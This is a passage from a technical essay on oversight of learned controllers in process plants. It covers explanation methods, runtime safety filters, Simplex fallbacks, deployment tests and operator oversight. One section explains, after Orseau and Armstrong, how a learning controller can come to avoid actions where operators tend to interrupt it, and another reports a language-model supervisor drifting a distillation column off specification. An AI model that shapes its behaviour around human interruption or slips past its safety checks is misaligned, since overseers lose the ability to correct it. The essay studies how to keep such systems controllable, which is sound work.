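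Explanations are supposed to help people make that distinction. Feature attribution, a common type, estimates how much each measurement contributed to an action. One method, SHAP, changes the inputs one at a time from reference values to their current values, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on the action.

Suppose the tank's policy would set the valve to 45 per cent at the reference level and outflow. If only the level changed to its present value, the policy would choose 37 per cent, and if only the outflow changed, it would choose 49. With both changes it proposes 39. The level's contribution is then

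½ · [(37 − 45) + (39 − 49)] = −9

and the outflow's contribution is

½ · [(49 − 45) + (39 − 37)] = +3

which together account for the move from 45 to 39. An operator who knows that the gauge is reading too high, and that the level is really at its reference value, can see that the level is the main reason for closing the valve. With a correct reading, the policy would have proposed 49 per cent. But an operator who doesn't know about the gauge would probably find "−9 because the level is high" convincing.

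*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies several kinds of explanation to a policy for controlling three air compressors at a tool factory. The policy was trained in a simulator and tested on the factory's recorded demand. On one representative day, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller, mainly by avoiding unnecessarily high pressure.

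Bezold and colleagues got their simplest explanation of the policy's behavior by varying its inputs. They held the pressure at fixed values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand step by step and recorded the policy's output. The output rose with demand and jumped where the policy brought in another compressor, much as an engineer would expect. This kind of test can include extreme conditions that never occurred in training, and anyone who understands compressors can read the resulting graph.

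The team also measured how much a small change in each input altered the policy's output. Both this method and SHAP usually ranked pressure first and the next demand forecast second. But in one set-up, SHAP ranked one compressor's load above the forecast, while the other method ranked the forecast above all the compressor loads. An operator who saw both rankings would have two different accounts of the same policy.

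Rankings can also mislead because they usually show the average size of each contribution but not its sign. A policy that closed the tank's valve when the level rose and one that opened it could have identical rankings. Bezold and colleagues avoided this by also plotting the direction of each effect, which showed that high pressure reduced compressor output and low pressure increased it, as they should.

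They also applied SHAP to a policy after only five rounds of training, and the load on one compressor now ranked first, ahead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only once the policy has learned to control the system reasonably well. An engineer can still treat an odd ranking as a sign that training has gone wrong, but the policy's actions may be wrong even when the ranking looks sensible.

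A predicted trajectory shows what should happen if the operator accepts a proposal, for example how the tank's level should change over the next ten minutes. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding a "What If" display of this kind to their adviser, whose probabilistic model already predicts ten minutes ahead. Operators can check a trajectory against what the plant does in the next few minutes, which they can't do with a list of input weights. But the prediction is a less independent check on the policy if it comes from the simulator used to train it. If that simulator has the wrong valve capacity, the policy will propose the wrong valve position and the predicted curve will still look fine.

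A surrogate tree is a short set of if-then rules that imitates the network, for example "if the level is above 1.1 metres and the outflow is low, set the valve to 30 per cent". Operators can read such rules easily, but Bezold and colleagues note that surrogates may be reliable only in conditions that are common in the training data. Operators most need good explanations in abnormal conditions, which are rare. If such conditions make up 0.5 per cent of the records, a tree could misrepresent the policy in all of them and still agree with it 99.5 per cent of the time.

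### Better decisions or more confidence

Bezold and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on operators. In the formaldehyde experiments, participants who found the adviser easier to understand also scored higher on awareness. That correlation does not show that explanations raise awareness, because people already following the process closely may have found the advice easier to understand. Participants who trusted the adviser more also reacted faster, which is useful only if the advice is right.

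A proper test would include wrong proposals and count how many of them operators accept. For example, operators could review 80 right proposals and 20 wrong ones, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong proposals accepted, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Total accepted | 82 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

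With explanations, operators accept 90 per cent of the controller's proposals instead of 82 per cent, and they would probably report more trust. But they make no more correct decisions than before, and they accept four more wrong moves. If a wrong move does more harm than a right one does good, the explanations have left the plant worse off, though a company that measured only acceptance and trust would conclude that they had helped.

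Explanations may be more useful to the engineers who release a policy than to the operators who supervise it, because an engineer can spend a day varying the inputs, investigating odd results and comparing methods. An operator with two minutes would probably get more from a predicted trajectory and a note of which measurement most influenced the proposal.

### When the controller learns from overrides

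Some controllers keep learning during operation. BCOOLER's engineers, for example, retrained it every day. An operator who overrides such a controller also changes the data it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how these overrides can distort what a controller learns.

In one example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

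Something similar could happen on a distillation column. Suppose a policy can either keep the usual steam flow for a reward of 0.6 or take one step to move to a lower flow, which earns 0 at first and then 1. Half the time, the operators switch back before the reward of 1 arrives, and the policy gets 0 instead. The discount factor is 0.9.

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, values a move by the best action available afterwards, so moving to the lower flow is worth

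0 + 0.9 · max(1, 0) = 0.9

Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually follows, including the operator's. On average this gives

0 + 0.9 · (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 0.45

Keeping the usual flow has a value of 0.6. The Q-learning policy therefore moves to the lower flow, while the Sarsa policy avoids it because operators tend to intervene at that flow.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. They also correct Sarsa by having its update use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. In the example, this correction raises the value of the lower flow from 0.45 to 0.9.

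The proofs depend on conditions that would be hard to meet in a plant. The number of states must be finite, and the learner must keep trying every action in each state. An interruption that always works in some situation could prevent the learner from doing so, so the theory requires the stop button to fail occasionally, though less and less often as learning continues. No plant operator would accept such a button on live equipment. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Many current deep reinforcement learning methods are of this type, including PPO, which Bezold and colleagues used for the compressors.

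Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data can also introduce a bias. If operators step in only when the product is about to spoil, the remaining records contain nothing but successes, like a log of accepted proposals.

A plant may not want a controller whose learning is unaffected by overrides. Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers have chosen the right reward. If operators keep restoring the steam flow because the product is becoming impure, and the reward takes no account of purity, Q-learning will continue to choose the lower flow however often they override it. Sarsa would avoid the lower flow, but might also avoid good settings that operators reject only because they are unfamiliar. The engineers need to find out why the operators intervened and correct the reward or the limits.

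None of this affects a policy whose weights stay fixed after release. The problem returns if engineers later train a new version on plant records, so they should mark every override in the data and record the reason.

### Keeping operators able to take over

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can do more harm than good. People often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the requirement creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for a faulty system. Green proposes that institutions show that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

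Green's argument is about government decisions. Plant operators have some advantages over officials because they are trained on the process and often see the results of a decision within minutes. But they face a similar risk of misplaced blame. An operator may have only 20 seconds to review a proposal during an alarm flood, but the log will still record that the operator accepted it.

A plant can measure whether its operators catch mistakes by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong recommendation. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because operators will stop trusting the system. To limit this danger, the plant should tell operators that tests exist, reveal each test immediately after the decision, and block the wrong value from reaching the valve. It would also have to suspend testing during real disturbances.

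Such tests produce results slowly. If the controller makes a proposal every 15 minutes and 1 in 100 is a test, an operator sees one about every three shifts, and 20 tests take more than 60 shifts. An operator who catches 18 of the 20 scores 90 per cent, but their true success rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 99 per cent. Pooling several operators' results gives a better estimate of whether review works at the plant, and may also make operators less worried that the tests threaten their jobs.

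Regular manual operation addresses the loss of skill more directly. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. This need not be expensive on a slow column. If five crews each spend one hour a week in manual control, the controller is off for 5 of the week's 168 hours, so the plant loses about 3 per cent of the controller's savings. Operators may welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where they switched to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

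Operators of fast or hazardous processes need simulator drills. According to Bainbridge, a crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn quick and accurate reactions. A plant that trained its policy in a simulator could adapt that simulator for drills, though operators would then learn the same errors as the policy. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so drills should also teach general strategies for diagnosing a problem.

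Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this argument, criticising engineers for treating variation in how people work as a liability when procedures and automation depend on people's ability to adapt. If that is right, a plant shouldn't judge its operators by how closely they follow the controller. An operator who rejects more proposals than colleagues do may be overcautious, or may be the only one checking them.

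Finally, a plant can limit how many units each operator supervises. The limit should reflect the worst hour, because units often share steam, power or cooling water. If the steam supply fails, four units that are easy to supervise on an ordinary day may all need attention at once.

Software might help detect when an operator is overloaded. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on process data, alarms and participants' actions, and it predicted with 95.8 per cent accuracy which participants would fail to handle the cooling fault. The model would need testing on experienced operators, since it learned from a few dozen people and one simulated plant. If it worked, a plant could use its warnings to call in a colleague before the operator fell too far behind.

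## Can limits and fallback controllers contain a wrong policy?

If software stops a bad proposal before it reaches the valve, an operator's failure to notice it does no harm. Supporters of supervised and unattended control both rely on this. The software's check is simpler than the operator's because it only has to establish that the plant could still be brought to a safe state afterwards, not whether a valve position of 39 per cent is better than 41.

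### Limits on average and limits at every step

Bloor and colleagues use the term statistical safety for limits that hold only on average, and hard safety for limits that hold at every step. They also separate safety during training, when the software explores, from safety in operation. Process plants usually need hard safety in both phases.

Training often enforces an average limit by penalizing violations, with the penalty's weight set by a Lagrange multiplier. This weight rises while violations exceed the permitted average and falls when they drop below it. The policy therefore has to break the limit repeatedly before the penalty has much effect, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a live column.

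Even the stricter form, in which a limit must hold with a stated probability at each step, can let violations add up over a long run. Suppose the level in the tank from the earlier sections must stay below the hazardous mark of 1.6 metres with 99.99 per cent probability in each second. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, so the policy could let the level exceed the mark for about three of them and still comply. Bloor and colleagues review methods that instead control the probability of a violation over the whole run. Engineers train the policy against a tighter limit, such as 1.5 metres, and adjust the gap until violations in simulation are rare enough.

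But these probabilities come from a simulator, and training cannot stop an individual bad action during operation. That requires a mechanism between the policy and the valve.

### Clamps and rate limits

The simplest mechanism is a clamp, which replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted one:

u = min(u_max, max(u_min, u_policy))

A clamp needs no model while the plant runs, and a technician can test it in minutes. For a clamp alone to guarantee that the plant stays within its limits, the plant must be safe even if the policy holds the worst permitted value forever. In the tank, the inflow at the upper clamp must not exceed the smallest possible outflow:

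0.02 · u_max ≤ smallest outflow

The next unit may stop drawing altogether, so only a permanently shut valve satisfies this condition, and any useful clamp merely buys time.

A rate limit restricts how fast the valve may move. Suppose the next unit draws 0.009 cubic metres per second, the valve is at 45 per cent, and a faulty policy starts to open it as fast as it can. The level rises from 1.0 metre to the hazardous mark in 109 seconds without a rate limit, and in about four and a half minutes with a limit of 10 percentage points a minute.

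The same limit slows down a correct policy. If the next unit stops drawing and the policy closes the valve at 10 points a minute, closing takes four and a half minutes and the level peaks at 1.61 metres, so the rate limit causes the accident it was meant to prevent. An engineer could avoid this by limiting only how fast the valve opens, if closing it quickly doesn't damage the next unit.

In a related design, the policy only adds a correction to a conventional controller's command. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) tested this on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, and they describe the conventional controller as a safety net. But the plant receives the sum of the two commands, so a large enough wrong correction outweighs a right command unless a clamp limits its size. Their design also activates the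 learned correction in states that a statistical model classifies as abnormal, whereas most plants would switch the learned controller off in those states.

### Simplex

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller, in this case the policy, with a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. A decision module chooses between them, switching to the fallback when the policy is about to cause trouble. Engineers developed the architecture in the 1990s for process control, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

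The architecture depends on distinguishing allowed states from recoverable ones. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from there, can keep the plant within its limits from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. Its state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because the car cannot brake in time.

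At each check, the decision module predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback controller acts. With R for the set of recoverable states and F(x, u) for the state that follows when action u is taken in state x, the guarantee needs two conditions:

F(x, u_policy) is in R whenever the policy's action goes ahead

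F(x, u_fallback) is in R for every x in R

On the tank, the fallback is to shut the inlet valve, which takes 20 seconds. Suppose the inflow can exceed the outflow by at most 0.01 cubic metres per second, so the level rises by at most 0.5 centimetres a second, and the decision module checks every 10 seconds. A level just under the takeover threshold at one check may be 5 centimetres higher at the next. If the full surplus continues until the valve is shut, the level rises by another 10 centimetres. Takeover must therefore start by

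1.6 − 0.005 · (10 + 20) = 1.45 metres

According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common way to set the threshold is to shrink the recoverable region by the maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

With a check every five minutes, the level could rise by 0.005 · (300 + 20) = 1.6 metres before the valve was shut. The threshold would have to be zero, meaning an empty tank, so a five-minute check is too slow. The threshold also depends on the assumed surplus. If the valve could be fully open when the next unit stops drawing, the surplus would be 0.02 cubic metres per second and the threshold for a 10-second check would fall to 1.30 metres.

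Shutting the valve also works only temporarily, because if the next unit keeps drawing 0.009 cubic metres per second, it empties a tank filled to 1.5 metres in under six minutes. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which deals with the emergency and hands control back, from a reversionary controller, which can continue the job at lower performance. The tank needs both, for instance a rule that shuts the valve and a PID controller that takes over once the level is safe.

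The best-known success of this approach comes from aviation. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable controller was a person, but Hobbs and colleagues stress that the checking mechanism does not depend on what it checks, so engineers can replace the main controller without verifying the safeguard again. That would be useful for a policy like BCOOLER's, which changed every day.

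Verifying the fallback controller in advance can be difficult, however. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback controller keeps proposing escape plans, and a monitor tests each one. If the latest plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. The fallback can therefore be a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues use one in a case study on preventing collisions in groups of F-16s.

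### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex replaces the policy's action completely, whereas a shield can change it only as much as safety requires. The ETA factory's action mask, which removed forbidden switching choices, was a simple shield. For continuous actions, such as setting a valve position, engineers often use a control barrier function.

A barrier function b is a number that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. For the tank it can be the distance to the hazardous mark, b = 1.6 − h, where h is the level. The shield allows only actions that satisfy

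db/dt + a · b ≥ 0

where a is a positive constant. In words, the remaining distance may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per second, so the level slows down as it approaches the mark. With inflow q₁ and outflow q₂, the condition becomes

q₁ ≤ q₂ + 2a · (1.6 − h)

If a = 0.01, the level is 1.5 metres and the outflow is 0.004 cubic metres per second, the inflow may be at most 0.006 cubic metres per second, so the valve may be at most 30 per cent open. The shield would pass on a policy's proposal of 25 per cent unchanged but reduce a proposal of 45 per cent to 30. When there are several actuators, the shield solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted combination closest to the proposal.

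The constant a determines how early the shield intervenes. At the same outflow, with a = 0.01, the shield starts to restrict a valve position of 45 per cent when the level reaches 1.35 metres. With a = 0.1, it does not intervene until 1.575 metres, and then does so abruptly.

The guarantee also requires that every safe state have at least one available action that satisfies the inequality, a condition designers can easily miss. Shutting the tank's valve always satisfies it if the valve moves at once. A valve that takes 20 seconds may not close quickly enough, so the barrier function must also include the valve's position, just as a car's safe distance from a wall depends on its speed. Hobbs and colleagues say the method's key challenge is finding a large set of states that meets this condition.

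*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) lists three practical problems with barrier functions in robots. The optimisation takes computing time, checking only the next instant can miss a failure that develops over several steps, and a policy trained without a shield encounters unfamiliar conditions once engineers add one.

Training the policy with the filter in place lets it learn how the filter changes its actions. In *FAITH* (2026), performance fell when the policy did not learn this, and safety fell slightly too. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. However, the policy may come to depend on the filter, so an engineer who later disables or loosens it would have to test the policy again.

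Some researchers also train the filter itself, since barrier functions are hard to derive for complicated equipment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that learned filters greatly reduced violations during training but had no formal guarantees. A learned filter may also fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the policy it checks. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a certificate for one kind of learned filter, but leaves for future work how to handle uncertainty about the system and how to use the filter on real equipment.

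### Predictive filters

A predictive filter simulates the policy's proposal before carrying it out. It applies the proposed action to a model of the plant, then follows a backup plan for a fixed number of steps. The proposal passes if

x(k) is within all limits for k = 1, 2, …, N

x(N) is in a set of states where the fallback can hold the plant indefinitely

Without the second condition, the simulation could end just before an accident. If the proposal fails, the filter looks for the smallest change that would make it pass.

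Suppose a policy sets the tank's valve once a minute. The level is 1.25 metres, the outflow is 0.004 cubic metres per second, and the policy proposes opening the valve to 70 per cent. After one minute the level would be 1.55 metres, which is within the limit. But if the backup plan then closed the valve, the level could rise by up to another 10 centimetres while it was closing, to 1.65 metres, which is over the limit. A filter that checked only the first minute would accept the proposal, but one that also simulated the backup plan would reduce the opening to 63 per cent.

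This result assumes that the next unit keeps drawing. If that unit stops as soon as the valve opens to 63 per cent, the level could reach 1.75 metres. A filter that allowed for this would let the valve open to only 43 per cent. Every predictive filter must assume something about what the rest of the plant will do, and more cautious assumptions leave the policy less room to be useful.

*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) combines a learned policy with a predictive filter on a construction machine. Unlike methods based on barrier functions, a predictive filter can handle limits that change during operation. According to the paper, a version that corrects only the next action can be short-sighted, too cautious or prone to oscillation. Looking further ahead helps, but according to Hobbs and colleagues it also makes the prediction more sensitive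 to noise.

### A predictive check on a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such a check on a process-industry benchmark. The supervisor in this simulation was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rather than a policy trained for the task by reinforcement learning. The check would work the same way with either, because its only input is the proposed set-points, but it would probably intervene at a different rate and for different reasons.

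The simulated column has 40 stages and separates two liquids. Every five minutes, the language model proposed target compositions for the products at the top and bottom, and a model predictive controller carried them out. Before each change, the checking software copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes, and tested the result against nine constraints on purity, liquid inventories, flows and actuators. If the simulation violated any of them, the software blocked the proposal, kept the last accepted targets, and logged which constraint had failed and by how much.

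After a 20 per cent increase in feed at one operating point, the language model without the check wrongly treated the disturbed composition as the new target in 6 of 10 runs and followed the column away from its specification. The check reduced the worst accumulated error over the hour from 11.46 to 0.774 and the median from 6.40 to 0.49.

But it did not return the column to specification within the hour in any of the runs that Rosenthal examined for recovery. Each early proposal moved the target only slightly and looked safe in its 30-minute simulation. By the time a proposal failed, the last accepted target had already drifted, and the software kept the column at that target. Adding one sentence to the language model's instructions eliminated the mistake in all ten runs and cut the median error to 0.126. Correcting the supervisor therefore worked better than containing it, at least for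 a fault that someone had already diagnosed.

Across 200 runs with the check, the software blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them for the same trivial reason. The target purity of the top product was 99 per cent, which was also its upper safety limit. The model predictive controller often settled slightly above the target, by at most 0.063 percentage points, and the check counted this as a violation. At one operating point, the specification itself failed the first check, and all 50 runs there ended immediately because there was no earlier target to fall back on.

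Rosenthal classifies 318 blocks as useful because they replaced a harmful proposal with the correct specification. In another 221, the proposal already matched the specification, so the replacement changed nothing, and 51 blocks ended the run. Only 56 blocks had any cause other than the badly placed limit, so at least 262 of the useful ones also resulted from it, which means the check often helped by accident. In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, the check blocked 11 of every 12 proposals, so the column ran on fixed targets, with an error equal to or lower than under the language model.

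The comparison with conventional control was also mixed. The unchecked language model had just over a third of the error of model predictive control alone when the column started far from its targets, but about 10 times the error when it had to hold the column steady against disturbances. Rosenthal recommends leaving steady regulation to the conventional controller, and setting targets and safety limits together, with a gap between them at least as large as the controller's usual offset.

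The test was easier for the check than a real plant would be, because the software predicted the column's behaviour with the same model that simulated the column. Its only errors came from disturbances that had not yet happened. A real plant would add errors in the model and the sensors.

### DEPLOY-RL

Another approach is to keep bad policies out of the plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test of a finished policy with three possible outcomes: deploy it, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller.

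The plant's engineers first write a contract that describes the conditions the policy must handle and how likely each is. In the experiments, 70 per cent of the conditions were normal and 30 per cent stressful, with noisy sensors, delays or drifting equipment. The software then runs the policy in simulation and scores it on its rate of violations, its worst outcomes and its recovery time. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The software concentrates its tests on conditions where the score is likely to be close to 0.8, where its estimate of the score is uncertain, and which the contract describes as likely. This took 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 320 for the most accurate standard alternative.

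A neural network uses these results to predict the policy's risk. To find out how far such predictions can be trusted, the researchers apply the network to about 500 other policies whose failure rates they have measured separately. For each unsafe policy they record how far the prediction fell short, then choose a correction q large enough to cover the shortfall in 90 per cent of all 500 cases. The rule is to deploy a policy only if

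predicted risk + q ≤ 0.05

With q = 0.02, for example, the predicted risk may be at most 0.03.

The method guarantees that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10 per cent, but the share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the method deployed 200 of 1,000 candidate policies, 100 of those 200 could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. A policy also counts as safe if it fails in no more than 5 per cent of the contract's conditions. For a paper machine with three eight-hour runs a day, that could mean about one failed run a week.

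The proof assumes that the new policy comes from the same process as the 500 calibration policies, that each stage uses separate data, that the risk-predicting network stays fixed, and that the permitted failure rate is below one half. Engineers will find the first assumption hard to meet because they usually train many policies and submit the one that looks best. Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection as a violation.

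They tested the method on a proprietary simulation of a paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process. It reached a definite decision for 88.6 per cent of policies, and 4.4 per cent of those it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4 per cent. These results are much better than the guaranteed level, but they hold only under the contract's conditions. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 30 per cent, the unsafe share rose to 19.4 per cent, and regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2 per cent.

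The conventional controllers also did badly by this measure. PID scored 22.3 per cent, ordinary model predictive control 18.7 per cent, and the more cautious version used as the fallback 11.2 per cent. Either the scoring penalises behaviour that plants tolerate every day, or the fallback is less trustworthy than the policies that pass. In both cases, abstaining and handing control to the fallback is not automatically safe, and a plant should put its fallback controller through the same tests as the policy.

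### Wrong models and shared faults

All these mechanisms except a plain clamp or rate limit predict what the plant will do, and the prediction may be wrong. If the tank's valve passed 0.025 cubic metres per second when fully open instead of 0.02, the predictive filter in the earlier example would still allow 63 per cent, and the level could reach 1.72 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend designing for a range of possible behaviour instead of a single model. If engineers know only that the valve passes between 0.02 and 0.025, the filter should use the higher figure and permit 51 per cent. The wheeled loader's filter also includes a margin for model error. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends predictive filters to learned models that estimate their own uncertainty, but these estimates can also be wrong, as they were in BCOOLER's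 early networks. A margin protects only against errors no larger than someone has foreseen, so engineers should keep comparing predictions with measurements and tighten the limits when they diverge.

A faulty sensor can defeat the policy, the checker and the fallback controller together. If the tank's gauge reads 20 centimetres too low, a takeover at an indicated 1.45 metres actually starts at 1.65 metres, when the level is already hazardous. The log would still show a correct response, because the logic worked as designed.

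Plausibility checks catch some of these faults. If the flow meters show a surplus of 0.01 cubic metres per second, the level should rise by 30 centimetres in a minute. If the gauge doesn't move, either it or a flow meter is wrong. The F-16 system monitors the equipment it depends on and does not act if any of it has failed. A process plant cannot always do the same, because a checker that switches itself off leaves the policy unchecked. Instead, the checker should hand over to a controller that doesn't need the failed sensor, or shut the process down. For serious hazards, a separate sensor is better, as in a safety instrumented system.

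A shared computer may also be a weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller and depends on the fallback and decision module running correctly. If all three run on one machine and it crashes, the valve stays in its last position.

### Failed recoveries and repeated switching

A fallback controller has to start from whatever state the policy has left the plant in. On Rosenthal's column, the target had already drifted when the fallback took over. At Yokkaichi, the fallback is an operator who may not have run the column by hand for years. Even an ordinary PID controller can start badly. If the policy has held the level 10 centimetres below the PID controller's set-point for an hour, the idle controller may have accumulated a large error and may open the valve fully when it takes over. Engineers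 normally prevent this by making the idle controller track the actual valve position. They should also test takeovers from the states the policy reaches, which may be more extreme than any the fallback has handled before.

A Simplex system can let the policy act only in states from which its fallback controller can recover, so a weak fallback tightly restricts the policy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation for mobile robots. It provides several fallback controllers and switches between them safely, which enlarges the region in which the learned controller may act.

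Critics of learned control can object that a fallback able to handle every state the policy may enter could simply run the plant all the time. This objection is strong when the fallback is a well-tuned conventional controller that performs about as well as the policy, and weak when the fallback is a safe but costly action, such as shutting a valve or stopping a machine. Hobbs and colleagues themselves advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements, because the extra parts add cost, testing, possible faults and openings for an attacker.

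Frequent takeovers also cause problems. Suppose a faulty policy always commands the tank's valve to open fully, and control returns to it as soon as the level drops below 1.45 metres. Control could switch between the policy and the fallback controller at nearly every 10-second check, thousands of times a day, and wear out the valve. If control returned to the policy only at 1.20 metres, a full cycle would take at least 100 seconds, but there could still be about 850 takeovers a day.

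A latch solves this by keeping the fallback in control until a stated condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the original Simplex design keeps control forever. They propose a way to return control safely and to retrain the policy on the mistake that caused the takeover. Retraining during operation would undo some of the value of earlier testing, so a plant might prefer to retrain offline. A reasonable compromise is to return control automatically after the first takeover and require a person's approval after, say, the third in an hour.

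False alarms also matter. One pilot said that a single unnecessary intervention by the F-16 system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Operators would likewise have good reason to disable a check that had blocked hundreds of proposals over a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### Harm within the limits

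A policy can obey every limit and still damage the equipment or spoil the product. Suppose the tank's policy switches the valve between 40 and 50 per cent every 10 seconds. The level moves by only half a centimetre, so no clamp, shield or filter on the level intervenes. But the valve makes 8,640 moves a day, compared with 96 if an operator adjusted it every 15 minutes. The ETA factory's policy likewise supplied water that was too cool without triggering the fallback.

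A shield that changes unsafe actions as little as possible leaves wasteful ones alone, which makes this kind of harm more likely to go unnoticed. Engineers can add limits on total valve travel, starts per day or time spent off specification. Breaches of these limits don't need a fast response, so the system can just alert someone. But each added limit creates another chance of a conflict like the one between target and limit on the distillation column.

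Poor economic performance is harder to catch, because no single measurement reveals it. A takeover within 30 seconds can prevent an overflow. But if a fair comparison with the fallback takes 30 pairs of days, a policy that wastes a few per cent of the fuel could run for two months before anyone had good evidence against it.

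## What evidence, standards and law require of each arrangement

Thirty pairs of days may be enough to show that a policy wastes fuel, but showing that it is safe takes far longer, because dangerous failures should be so rare that most plants never see one. Functional-safety standards, which cover equipment used to prevent accidents, therefore allow little reliance on any ordinary controller for safety. European law partly follows the same approach.

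### What operating hours prove

Suppose a policy fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for T hours without a failure is

exp(−λ · T)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

λ_max = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

The 35-day trial at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, which puts the bound at 0.0036 failures per hour, or one every 12 days. A policy that failed on average once every 1,000 hours would have had a 43 per cent chance of completing the trial without a failure. ENEOS's record is roughly four years of continuous running if one ignores shutdowns, which lowers the bound to about 0.00009 failures per hour, or three in four years.

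For comparison, a safety function that works continuously must stay below 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour to reach even SIL 1, the lowest grade. Showing that it does takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. One such failure in that time raises the time needed to about 474,000 hours.

A company could instead run 34 columns for a year each, but only if the same policy ran all of them in similar conditions. Each site that uses Yokogawa's method trains its own model, so hours from different sites can't simply be added together. A thousand copies of a simulator running at real speed would cover 300,000 hours in less than two weeks, but would reveal only the failures that the simulator can reproduce. At the ETA factory, 90 simulated days did not show the temperature shortfall that appeared in three real days.

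The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. A policy fails when it meets conditions it handles badly, rather than by wearing out like a valve. If these conditions arise once in ten years on average, there is a 67 per cent chance that four years will pass without them. Brazendale (1995) made a similar point about computer-based safety systems, arguing that nobody can test one fully, so an untried set of inputs may one day make it open a valve at the wrong time. The earlier hours also lose much of their value as evidence when the plant changes its feed supplier or retrains the policy.

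Evidence is easier to collect for short, repeated tasks. After n successes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per attempt. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for SHaRe-RL's connector task would take about 3,000 insertions without a failure. At 3.5 seconds each, that is less than three hours of insertion time. This is an advantage for unattended robot cells, provided the test parts vary as much as those in production, because tests on one batch of connectors are weak evidence about connectors from another supplier.

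### Why an independent safety system is easier to trust

Suppose the tank from the earlier sections holds a hazardous liquid, and its owner will tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years. After four years without a failure, the policy could still cause up to 0.75 dangerous rises in liquid level a year. A separate trip, a safety function that shuts the inlet when the level gets too high, must stop all but 1 in 750 of them. That requirement falls within SIL 2, which covers risk reduction by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

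Engineers can test the trip in minutes by raising the level signal and checking that the valve shuts. By the same 3/n rule, 300 successes in a row would show that it fails less than once in 100 demands. In practice, they mostly calculate the figure from failure data on the parts and repeat the test at intervals. They can't test the policy's rare failures this way, because nobody knows which conditions cause them.

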